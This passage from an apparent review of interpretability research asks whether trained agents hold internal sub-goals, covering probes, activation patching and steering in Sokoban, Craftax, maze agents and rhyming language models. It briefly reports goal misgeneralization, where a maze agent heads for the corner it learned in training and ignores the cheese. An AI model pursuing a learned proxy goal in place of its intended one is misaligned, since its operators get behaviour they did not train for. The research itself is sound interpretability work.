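Allchin measured the reward as a share of the best achievable and trained a linear probe to read the true state from the activations, splitting the data by episode. He also trained the same kind of recurrent network directly on the states. It learned them perfectly, so if a state is missing from the reward-trained agent, the agent failed to learn it even though the network had the capacity to represent it. The table compares PPO with A2C, an older and weaker algorithm, on parity and on a task in which the agent must make a binary number divisible by 3.

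| Task and algorithm | Share of best achievable reward | Random play | Probe accuracy above always guessing the commonest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, A2C | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Parity, PPO | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Divisible by 3, A2C | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Divisible by 3, PPO | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With five times as much training, A2C caught up in both reward and probe accuracy on divisibility by 3. On parity, it stayed at the level of random play and learned nothing that the probe could detect.

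Allchin's candidate explanation concerns how much the final reward reveals about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Suppose the agent controls each later step with probability c, and that its later choices do not yet respond to the symbols it sees. With s steps left, the learning signal for the current action is then at most proportional to

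( c + (1 − c)σ )ˢ

where σ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity σ is 0, so with c = 0.5 and ten steps to go the bound has fallen to about a thousandth. An agent that reacts to later symbols can escape the bound, which therefore describes an obstacle at the start of learning and does not prove that learning is impossible.

Parity belongs to a class called permutation automata, in which no symbol leads two different states to the same successor, so the agent can never safely forget the past. Allchin generated 153 new automata and counted a failure when a linear probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. Using a non-linear probe changed few of these results, so the failures probably did not occur just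 because the state was encoded in a form that a linear probe could not read.

Most agents that failed the probe also earned little reward, and only 2 of the 106 reached 85 per cent of the best achievable. In this population, then, agents that earned high reward had usually learned the stage of their task, but not always. PPO also solved a task in which the agent must obtain a credential, hold it and later submit it, which is similar to fetching a key for a door. Stages that persist once reached seem to be much easier to learn from reward than running counts. These were small networks on small tasks, with at most 20 states.

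Agents whose state could be decoded did not always perform well either. In one task the symbols had to end in 101, and the probe read the state well, yet the agents fell at least a quarter short of the best reward. Allchin edited the activations along the direction that the probe had found and checked whether the agent switched to the action appropriate to the new state. Across five training runs, it switched in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, against 4 to 7 per cent for edits in a random direction. In two runs the probe's direction worked no better than a random one, so only some of the agents trained on the same task with the same algorithm seemed to use the decoded state.

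Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5, a family of language models. On a short counting task, the probe read the state with 87 per cent accuracy, against about 14 per cent by chance, before the model was trained on the task. A pretrained model should therefore be compared with itself before reinforcement learning. In one run, the reward later fell to 6 per cent of the maximum, while the probe still read the state with 78 per cent accuracy.

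### Plans that are decodable but unused

Language models offer a larger test of the same gap. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second, to find out whether a model already represents the rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line. They tested models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3.

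Their probes predicted the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, and did much better there than at the positions just after it. This advantage grew with model size, from 0.11 in Gemma-3 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text. Those probes did no better than a baseline that used only word or word-piece frequencies when predicting eight words or word-pieces ahead, about the usual distance to the rhyme. The rhyme signal therefore did not come from a general ability to predict text that far ahead.

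Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the signal. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied activations from the second run into the first. If the copied activations drive the rhyme, the model should now rhyme with "fear". This technique, called activation patching, resembles steering but takes the new activations from another run. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

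| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model relied on the information at the line break. Every other model used the first line's last word when producing the rhyme, even where a probe could decode the rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may attend strongly to the rhyme word and so pick up information about it that no later computation uses. From the probe results alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that several models used a plan stored at the line break.

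In the Gemma-3 model, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, which move information between positions. Patching the path through those heads produced 90 per cent of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. The patching experiments used only five pairs of lines, but a separate steering experiment with more data supported the same conclusion for the three largest models.

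Even the Gemma-3 result does not show an objective that organises what comes before it, because Ma and Rui scored only whether the final word rhymed. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* notes that stronger accounts of planning require an intervention to change both the future target and the context that prepares for it. In the maze, the intervention would have to change the agent's route as well as the key it takes.

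## Planned sub-goals and cue-bound reflexes in two trained agents

The Sokoban agent allows that kind of intervention. Bush and colleagues read whole routes from its activations, changed them, and concluded that the agent plans. Thomas Bush then tried similar tools on an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game, but he could neither find its objectives in the activations nor steer it towards new ones. The two agents differ in their networks, games and rewards, any of which might explain the different results.

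### The Sokoban agent

A Sokoban board has four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good.

Bush and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for getting all four into place, and −0.01 for each step. The designers therefore specified "this box on a target" as an objective. But most pushes in a solution only move a box from one empty square to another. These pushes brought no positive reward, and the agent had to learn which of them to make.

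The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It updates each square's activations mainly from those of the same square and its eight neighbours. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick". Its activations carry over from one move to the next. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of the unseen levels in a standard test set.

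### Reading the plan square by square

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on that square and its neighbours. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that an agent planning in this game would keep a separate piece of the plan for each square. For each square, their probes predicted the next push of a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did.

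The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes with macro F1, which measures how well a probe identifies each of the five answers (up, down, left, right and never) and averages the five results. A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the scores for the network's last layer.

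| What the probe predicts | What the probe receives | Score from activations | Score from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box | One square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | Three-by-three patch | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Agent's next arrival | One square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next arrival | Three-by-three patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The agent sees the whole board, so its observation contains everything needed to work out a solution. A linear probe can decode much of that solution from the agent's activations, but it can't compute the solution from the board.

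Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action at each of the next ten steps. These probes received the entire grid of activations and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than the observation baseline. The agent seems to store what will happen at each place rather than a numbered list of moves, so the researchers would have found little sign of a plan if they had probed only for the list.

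### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues applied the probes after every tick and watched the plan develop. Some routes grew forward from a box, one square after another. Others grew backward from a target until they met a route coming the other way. The network often extended several routes in the same tick, whereas standard planning algorithms extend one possibility at a time.

The plan also changed when it contained a mistake. In one level, the first decoded route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the probes showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they illustrate how the network can revise a plan but don't show how often it does.

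Bush and colleagues measured the improvement more systematically by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. These "thinking steps" gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior more and more accurately. Because the agent had not yet moved, the probes could not have been picking up a movement already under way. This is good evidence that the probes pass the timing test, which OpenAI Five's decoders did not pass.

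Another set of levels contained a trap. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target gives an immediate reward of 1, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent must first push the near box out of the way, which gives no reward. Training used a discount rate of 0.97, so a final reward of 10 that arrives 30 steps later is still worth 4.0. Forgoing the immediate reward is therefore better, but an agent can only determine this by taking the far end of the corridor into account.

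When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. It needed three thinking steps to do as well when the corridor was 14 squares long. The probes suggest that long corridors took more time because the plan began with the tempting push and changed only when another route, growing backward from the far box, reached the entrance. The agent then pushed the near box aside.

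Pushing the box aside, much like fetching the key in the maze, earns no reward itself and is useful only for what it makes possible later. The agent chose to push the box after its internal route had reached the place where the push mattered.

The researchers also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent's plan used the shortcut in three of the five examples shown and did not use it in the other two. These cases satisfy the scene test because the goal stayed the same while the scene changed, but the evidence consists only of examples.

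The network even planned routes from boxes to targets on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, leaving nothing to push the boxes. The planning itself resembles a reflex in this respect, because the presence of boxes and targets seems to be enough to start the search, whether or not the result can be of any use.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the agent follows it. The probe has a vector of 32 numbers for each of its five answers. Adding the vector for "never" to a square's activations should make the network treat that square as one it will not use, and adding the vector for "right" should put a rightward move or push there in the plan.

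The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In one kind, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had gone that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size in the same places.

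| Layer edited | Agent rerouted | Random vectors | Box rerouted | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded quite often in several of these cases, and their success rate varied widely between sets. A strong enough disturbance along the short route may leave the long route as the only intact plan. The clearest result is therefore the rerouting of boxes at the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

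Requiring the agent to finish the level rules out the possibility that the edits merely damaged it. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. When they left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction, success rates fell, particularly for rerouting the agent. Avoiding unwanted squares appears to matter more in planning the agent's walk than in planning the boxes' routes.

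Bush and colleagues also used the vectors to improve the agent's play. They made 200 more levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. At the corridor's entrance, they added the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor. This edit worked very well at the second layer. The agent pushed the obstructing box out of the way, even though the edit did not touch the box's square.

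Bush and colleagues inserted the step "go into the corridor", and the agent cleared the entrance in order to carry it out. This is the strongest evidence in the study that one part of the plan can produce another. At the same layer, directly inserting the push that would clear the entrance worked no better than inserting a random vector, but at the third layer it worked much better than inserting the corridor step. They suggest that the network checks for conflicts at or just after the second layer and updates the boxes' routes at the third.

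### How the network draws a route

The probes show that a plan grows, but not what makes it grow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, using a separately trained network of the same design. That network was trained with the same rewards, except that the penalty for each step was 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel has one activation per square, so it forms a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and classified 59 as "path channels". For example, some are active on squares from which the agent will push a box right, and others on squares from which it will walk up. Researchers can therefore read the plan from individual channels without training a probe.

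The network builds a route in roughly four stages.

1. It activates the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Small sets of weights, called kernels, copy this activation to the next square in the same direction. Some kernels extend routes forward from boxes and others extend them backward from targets. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.
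3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels carry it back along the route, which erases the dead end and lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The kernels encode where a push in each direction leads, which is part of a model of the game. Nobody supplied this model or trained the network to predict the next state.

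Taufeeque and colleagues tested the parts of this account separately. They first erased the network's memory of some channels at every step, so that it had to recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

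To test the third stage, they reversed the negative activation near a wall. In their example, the network then drew a route straight through the wall instead of abandoning the dead end. To test the fourth stage, they removed the weights connecting two competing directions, and both routes remained active.

The network can also postpone part of a plan. Its short-term channels hold the pushes of roughly the next ten steps, and its long-term channels hold later ones. When two boxes need to pass through the same square, the first moving right and the second moving down, "push right" in one short-term channel suppresses "push down" in another until the first box has passed. A long-term channel stores the second push in the meantime. The suppression then ends, and the second push moves into the short-term channel. The tabular agent that solved the Tower of Hanoi had no place to store a postponed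 objective like this.

Editing the channels directly also steered the agent more reliably than using probes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's action at each of 10,000 moments. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for a probe. These channels scored lower than the box channels because they only affect what the agent does when it isn't pushing a box. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but did not control it.

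In a further experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished routes into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares instead, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to select whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one because the kernels need more time to build a long route. The reward penalises the agent for every step, but the plan does not represent that penalty.

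Four more networks trained from different random starting points had similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. However, all five networks share a design that suits the game unusually well.

### The Craftax agent

*Craftax* (2024) describes a game based on Crafter, with 65 achievements instead of 22. As in Crafter, an achievement earns a reward only the first time it is completed in an episode. The reward is 1, 3, 5 or 8, depending on how advanced the achievement is. The agent also gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health it recovers or loses. The designers first tried a reward of 1 for every achievement, but agents that went down into the dungeons soon died there and learned to stay away. The higher rewards were meant to make the risk worthwhile.

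In *Searching for Goals*, Bush reports on a transformer with about five million weights that learned to play Craftax over a billion steps. Like the DRC network, it has no built-in planner, but it differs in working from a stored series of recent observations. Bush chose Craftax because he thought that its long chains of achievements might encourage an agent to reason about distant goals and that he could then redirect this reasoning.

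He trained linear probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which achievement it would complete, which item it would obtain or what it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so was the observation baseline, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often made the next objective obvious. Moon and colleagues did not compare their Crafter probes with such a baseline.

Bush then tried to make the agent pursue an objective by adding the probe's vector for that objective to the agent's activations, but this did not work. From these two results, he concluded that the agent does not appear to represent its goals explicitly.

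The second result supports this conclusion better than the first, because a probe can barely beat the baseline when the scene already predicts the answer. The probe may also learn the wrong vector in that case. Suppose that the agent nearly always drinks when it is next to water. A probe for "drink next" could succeed by detecting water, and adding its vector might then change the network's representation of the scene without changing the agent's sub-goal. The failure of steering is therefore stronger evidence against the vectors that Bush tried than against the existence of any such variable.

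### Transplanting an objective

Bush had more success when he changed the network's weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed during play. He first trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a different reward. One copy was rewarded only for killing cows, for instance, and others only for making torches or building bridges across water. He penalised changes to the weights during this extra training.

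He then ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most altered ones into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough for the original agent to earn as much under the new reward as the copy that had received the extra training.

Bush interprets this as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes". On this view, the agent has learned separate tendencies, such as hunting cows and gathering coal, which the scene activates. The extra training strengthens one tendency so that it overrides the others more often. The agent need not work out how killing a cow will help it later. These tendencies resemble the cue-bound reflexes defined earlier, though the experiment did not test whether the agent would still pursue a cow or a torch when it had no use for one. The idea that agents consist of many such context-triggered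 tendencies is known as shard theory.

Bush leaves open the possibility that the altered weights belong to a part of the network that evaluates actions against particular goals. Changing them would make the network rate "approach the cow" more highly. This would give the agent something more like a goal, although the network might still evaluate only the next move. Bush thinks long-term planning is unlikely, but he calls the evidence inconclusive on whether the agent has some other goal-related information.

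The transplant result fits both explanations, because under either one, changing a few weights would make the agent hunt more cows. Raising the value of the key's position would have a similar effect on the corridor agent, which has no variable for "get the key". Some of the concentration that Bush found may also come from his method, since the penalty on changing weights could have favored a few large changes over many small ones.

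The transplanted objectives were also not new to the agent. Most were achievements that had already earned a reward in ordinary play, and the others were actions that help with exploration. Bush points out that he found sets of weights associated with particular goals, but no common mechanism that he could direct toward an arbitrary goal.

A weight transplant changes the agent's disposition for all later episodes, whereas the pushes represented in the Sokoban agent's short-term channels change within an episode, once the box has moved.

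### Why the results differ

The steering test was harder in Craftax than in Sokoban. The edited Sokoban agent took a different route but still put every box on a target, whereas the Craftax vectors were supposed to replace one objective with another. Sokoban has no equivalent test because the game has only one goal. The Craftax agent might represent a route to a nearby tree in its activations even if it has no variable for "get wood", and Bush's probes were not designed to find such a variable.

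The choice of what to probe for could also account for part of the difference. The Sokoban agent would have looked unpromising too if Bush and colleagues had only tried to predict its next ten actions. They saw something similar in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player eats food and avoids ghosts. Probes for where the agent would go during the rest of the episode had little success, but probes limited to the next 16 steps worked, at least for predicting which squares the agent would visit. Negative results in Craftax could likewise mean that the agent represents its future in a form that nobody has yet probed for.

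Besides affecting the baseline, the scene may change what the network needs to store. If a weighted sum of the observation is enough to identify the next objective, the network has little need to compute and store that objective separately. It can map an observation of a table and some wood directly to the actions that make a tool. A Sokoban board shows just as much, but finding the next push takes many steps of computation, and the network has to store the partial results. Comparing the Craftax probes only at moments when the observation baseline is wrong could separate the two effects. If the activations did no better even there, the case against a stored objective would be stronger.

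The Sokoban agent has another reason to look ahead: some moves can't be undone, and one careless push can lose it the final reward of 10. In Craftax, an agent that goes for coal before wood can usually return for the wood, unless it dies in a fight. Sokoban is also fully predictable, so a route planned at the start stays valid. A detailed plan is less useful when a monster may interrupt it, which would fit the shorter horizon that Bush and colleagues found in Mini PacMan.

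Architecture probably helps, since the DRC network has a place for every square of the board and Craftax's transformer was not built that way. But the DRC network's recurrence is not essential. Bush and colleagues trained a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves, and found that it also represented the boxes' routes and the agent's own. The boxes' routes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and the agent's up to about the sixteenth. Steering worked best in the first block, even though probes were more accurate in later blocks.

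*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) describes a related trade-off in other recurrent Sokoban networks. At first, the plan decoded from a four-layer model was more complete than the one from a two-layer model, but the two-layer model caught up within a few steps and solved nearly as many levels. Networks can apparently spread the same planning over layers or over time. Since different architectures planned in Sokoban, and the DRC design gave weaker results in Mini PacMan, architecture is probably not the whole explanation.

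Rewards may be just as important. Craftax rewards each achievement directly, so training can produce a reflex for each one. The agent can learn to make a pickaxe because making one is rewarded, without representing that a pickaxe is also needed for mining. Mini PacMan likewise rewards every piece of food. Sokoban also rewards individual boxes, but an agent that takes each reward as soon as it can will fall into traps like the blocked corridor. It has to learn when to pass up a reward of 1 to get more later.

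These explanations overlap, and no experiment has yet tested them one at a time. Training the transformer on Sokoban would show how much depends on architecture. Training it on a version of Craftax that rewards only a late achievement would be more relevant to latent sub-goals, because the wood, the table and the pickaxe would then be purely instrumental. Such an agent might never reach the late achievement, which is presumably one reason designers reward the earlier ones.

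Even in the well-understood Sokoban agent, no one has identified an equivalent of "get the key next". Its channels hold routes for several boxes at once. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save walking. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain how or when the network switches between boxes. They also found that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, could change which plan it chose in ways unrelated to finding the best solution.

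## How an object in view selects the next objective

Sokoban's boxes all look alike, so it is hard to tell which one the agent is pursuing at any moment. Mazes with a few distinct objects are easier to study because researchers can move or replace an object and trace the effect through the network to where the agent goes.

The maze agents in this work are convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each number in a channel depends mainly on the corresponding part of the image, so a channel that responds to keys also shows where the key is. These networks have no memory, so at every step they must recompute anything that resembles an objective from the current image.

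### A network that looks for cheese

The first detailed study of this kind, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined a network that other researchers had trained to find a single object, a piece of cheese, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. The cheese was the goal itself, so the study shows how a visible object becomes a destination but involves no intermediate objective.

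During training, the cheese was always in the maze's top-right five-by-five squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, which is an example of goal misgeneralization. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) likewise reported that a maze network kept moving to the top-right corner even with no explicit goal present.

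The layout of the maze partly determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the two divided, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese, with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful, and accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it.

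They also argued that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close, even if the walk is long. Their evidence was that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which would be a purely visual cue, improved the prediction after they controlled for the number of steps. But leaving this distance out lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its estimated effect was zero or reversed in four of the 13 networks they analyzed.

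About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved. To test whether these channels contributed only the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40 per cent when it was elsewhere.

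A comparison with 11 randomly chosen channels gave weaker support. Replacing the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent when the location of the cheese was random and 0.88 per cent when it was unchanged. Replacing the random channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, respectively. As expected, location mattered only for the cheese channels. But if those channels had carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88 per cent change should have been close to zero.

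### Redirection by one activation

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a square of their choice. The agent often walked to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure how often this worked, they took the one direct route to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to each correct step:

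P = [ π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁) ]^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and π(a|s) is the probability of the correct action a in state s. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. An agent with a 0.647 probability of taking each step correctly completes a ten-step route without a mistake about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at a probability of 0.695.

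The edits worked less well the further the target square lay from the route to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still went to the top right in most examples. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

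A second kind of edit affected all the channels at that layer. The researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". The agent mostly ignored the cheese when they subtracted this vector from its activations as it moved through the maze. Adding the vector made no difference. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position.

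In an earlier post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) suggested that subtracting the vector stopped the agent from seeing cheese at one particular place. This would explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the agent could already see the cheese. In many mazes, the edited agent behaved just as it would with no cheese, but in a few it did not.

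A reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. One reply was that any motivation must break down into simple operations like this, so changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is is one way to change what it seeks. Both descriptions fit the experiments, because in a maze with one object, a variable for "the cheese is here" has the same effect on behaviour as a variable for "go here". Telling them apart requires a scene with several objects, where the agent can see an object without pursuing it yet.

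### Three keys and a gem

The game Heist provides such scenes. The agent has to steal a gem that lies behind a blue, a green and a red lock, which it must open in that order with keys of matching colours. *EnvGen* (2024) confirms that only stealing the gem earns a score. In training, the keys are therefore useful only as a means to the gem, unlike the towers in Dota 2 or the achievements in Craftax.

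Learning to fetch unrewarded keys is difficult. A PPO agent's score in Heist rose from 29.6 to 71.0 when Moon and colleagues added the extra training phase they had used in Crafter.

For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student trained a small network on Heist and studied how it chooses among the keys and the gem. The network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese network. It learned with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited number of generated levels and reached an average reward of 9.99, which is consistent with a single reward of 10 for the gem.

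The student first tested how the network's activations depend on the object ahead, using a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The agent walked to the object once. At each step, the student showed the network four versions of the scene, each with a different object (the blue key, green key, red key or gem), and recorded the activations. The student called these "parallel rollouts". Since the agent's position and route were the same in all four, any difference in the activations came from the object.

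The same channels were active in all four versions, at different strengths. The student did not find a separate set of channels for each key, like the channels that tracked one object in the cheese network. A channel's average activation over time followed a curve of nearly the same shape for all four objects, but at different heights. The average correlation between the curves was 0.956 in one convolutional layer, conv3a, and 0.931 in a later one, conv4a.

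Some of this similarity was inevitable, because the four versions showed the same walk through the same maze. Each version also contained only one object, so the object in view was always the one to fetch. The height of a curve might therefore encode the object's appearance rather than its status as the target.

Complete levels, where several objects are visible at once, are more informative. There the student found that channels' average activations jumped each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the values around that location rose to nearly zero. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

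A collected key also disappears from the picture. The negative values could therefore lift because the network has finished with an objective or simply because it detects one fewer object, and recordings alone are not enough to tell which.

### What the probes found

The student trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent had to collect next and which direction it had to move. The layers appear below in the order the network computes them. The last three, whose names begin with "fc", are fully connected, so they combine information from all parts of the image.

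| Probe accuracy | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

According to the student, the network first identifies the target and then works out how to get there. The scores for the next object fit this account, since they peak early and then decline. The scores for direction fit it less well. They are highest at fc2, but the score at conv3a is within four percentage points of that, and the scores dip between the two layers.

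A probe on the whole of the first layer, conv1a, scored 20 per cent, although single channels in that layer could detect a blue key, a red key or the gem with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The probe receives all of those channels, so its low score probably reflects a problem in fitting it. The near-chance score for direction at the last layer, fc3, is also unlikely to mean that the information has been lost, because the network derives its action from that layer.

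The 99.3 per cent score is weaker evidence for a latent sub-goal than it looks. The order of the keys never varies, so the next object is always the first one in the order that is still in the maze. If the blue key is visible, for example, it is next. Anyone with a list of the visible objects could predict the target perfectly, and the network might achieve the same score by recognising which objects are left. The timing test does not strengthen the evidence, because the first frame of an episode is already enough to identify the next object.

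### Changing which object the agent takes

The interventions took place in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93 per cent of runs it took the blue key first, even though the maze had no locks. Determining whether this is a cue-bound reflex requires tests designed around useless objects. Here, the 93 per cent rate served as the baseline for measuring the interventions' effects.

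The student's simplest intervention was to add the same number, or offset, to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Offset | Object taken | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | None | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

The agent still found its way through the maze, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. The gem was hardest to select in the later layers. An offset in conv1a sent the agent to the gem in 50 per cent of runs, while an offset in conv4a did so in at most 3 per cent.

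The student's explanation is that activations rise over an episode, so adding a positive number at the beginning makes them look like those of a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green key is next. The offset of 4.8 is a plausible size for this, since it is about 40 per cent of the rise in channel 18 over a whole episode.

This explains the green key but not the red one. If a moderate increase imitates the stage after the blue key, a larger increase should imitate the stage after the green key and select the red key, but in conv4a a decrease selected the red key. The student had no firm explanation and noted that one could not predict which offset would select which object. The 94 per cent is also the best result from a search over many offsets, and such a search may find a number that happens to favour one arm or object without imitating any stage of the game.

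It is also unclear whether the offset selects an object or a direction. The student describes randomising each object's position within its arm. Unless the objects also swapped arms between runs, an offset that made the agent turn in a particular direction would look the same as one that made it pursue the green key.

### Objects or regions

A second intervention gave a clearer result. The student zeroed the activations in the regions corresponding to three of the four arms. The walls hadn't changed and the agent could still go anywhere, but it always went to the fourth arm. When that arm held the green key, the agent took it and ignored the blue one.

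These activations normally approach zero once the agent has collected an object. Setting them to zero therefore keeps the network closer to its ordinary operation than the offsets do, and the student regarded this intervention as the stronger causal evidence.

Erasing the negative values also helps to interpret them. The student described them both as marking places still worth visiting and as holding back later objectives until their turn comes. If they held objectives back, the agent should have been free to go to the arms whose values were erased. It avoided those arms, which supports the first description.

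The student then shuffled the objects among the arms. The agent still avoided the arms that had been set to zero, regardless of what was in them. By removing channels one at a time, the student found a set of 13 out of 32 that was enough to produce this avoidance in every run. Removing a single channel from the set reduced the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

The variable with the best causal support in this network therefore encodes regions of the maze. A variable for "get the blue key" should follow the key when it moves to another arm, and erasing that variable should leave the agent willing to enter the old arm for something else. Erasing a region instead made the agent unwilling to enter that arm for something else. The distinction hardly matters in normal play, because the network recomputes the map of regions from each new picture, so the map updates when the keys move.

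But the map does not explain the order in which the agent collects the objects. At the start of an episode it has collected none of them, so the network should mark all their regions. Something else has to make the agent go to the blue key first. Given the parallel rollouts and the effect of the offsets, this may be the strength of the activations, but neither experiment isolates it. A better test would be an edit that sends the agent to the green key, whichever arm the student puts it in.

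The evidence so far suggests that the visible objects determine which region the agent enters next, through an internal map that changes during the episode. This map goes beyond the fixed ratings of the single-goal agents, but the corridor agent's values would behave similarly, since they also change once the agent holds the key. The evidence does not yet establish that a separate variable specifies the next object.

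The student also tested whether the shared channels contained a separate code for each object. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. The student trained five on each of two layers, with four times as many features as channels. The agent played about as well with the re-expressed activations as with its own, but individual features still responded to several objects at different strengths. Redirecting the agent by editing one of these features at one location usually required values above the 99.9th percentile of values in normal play.

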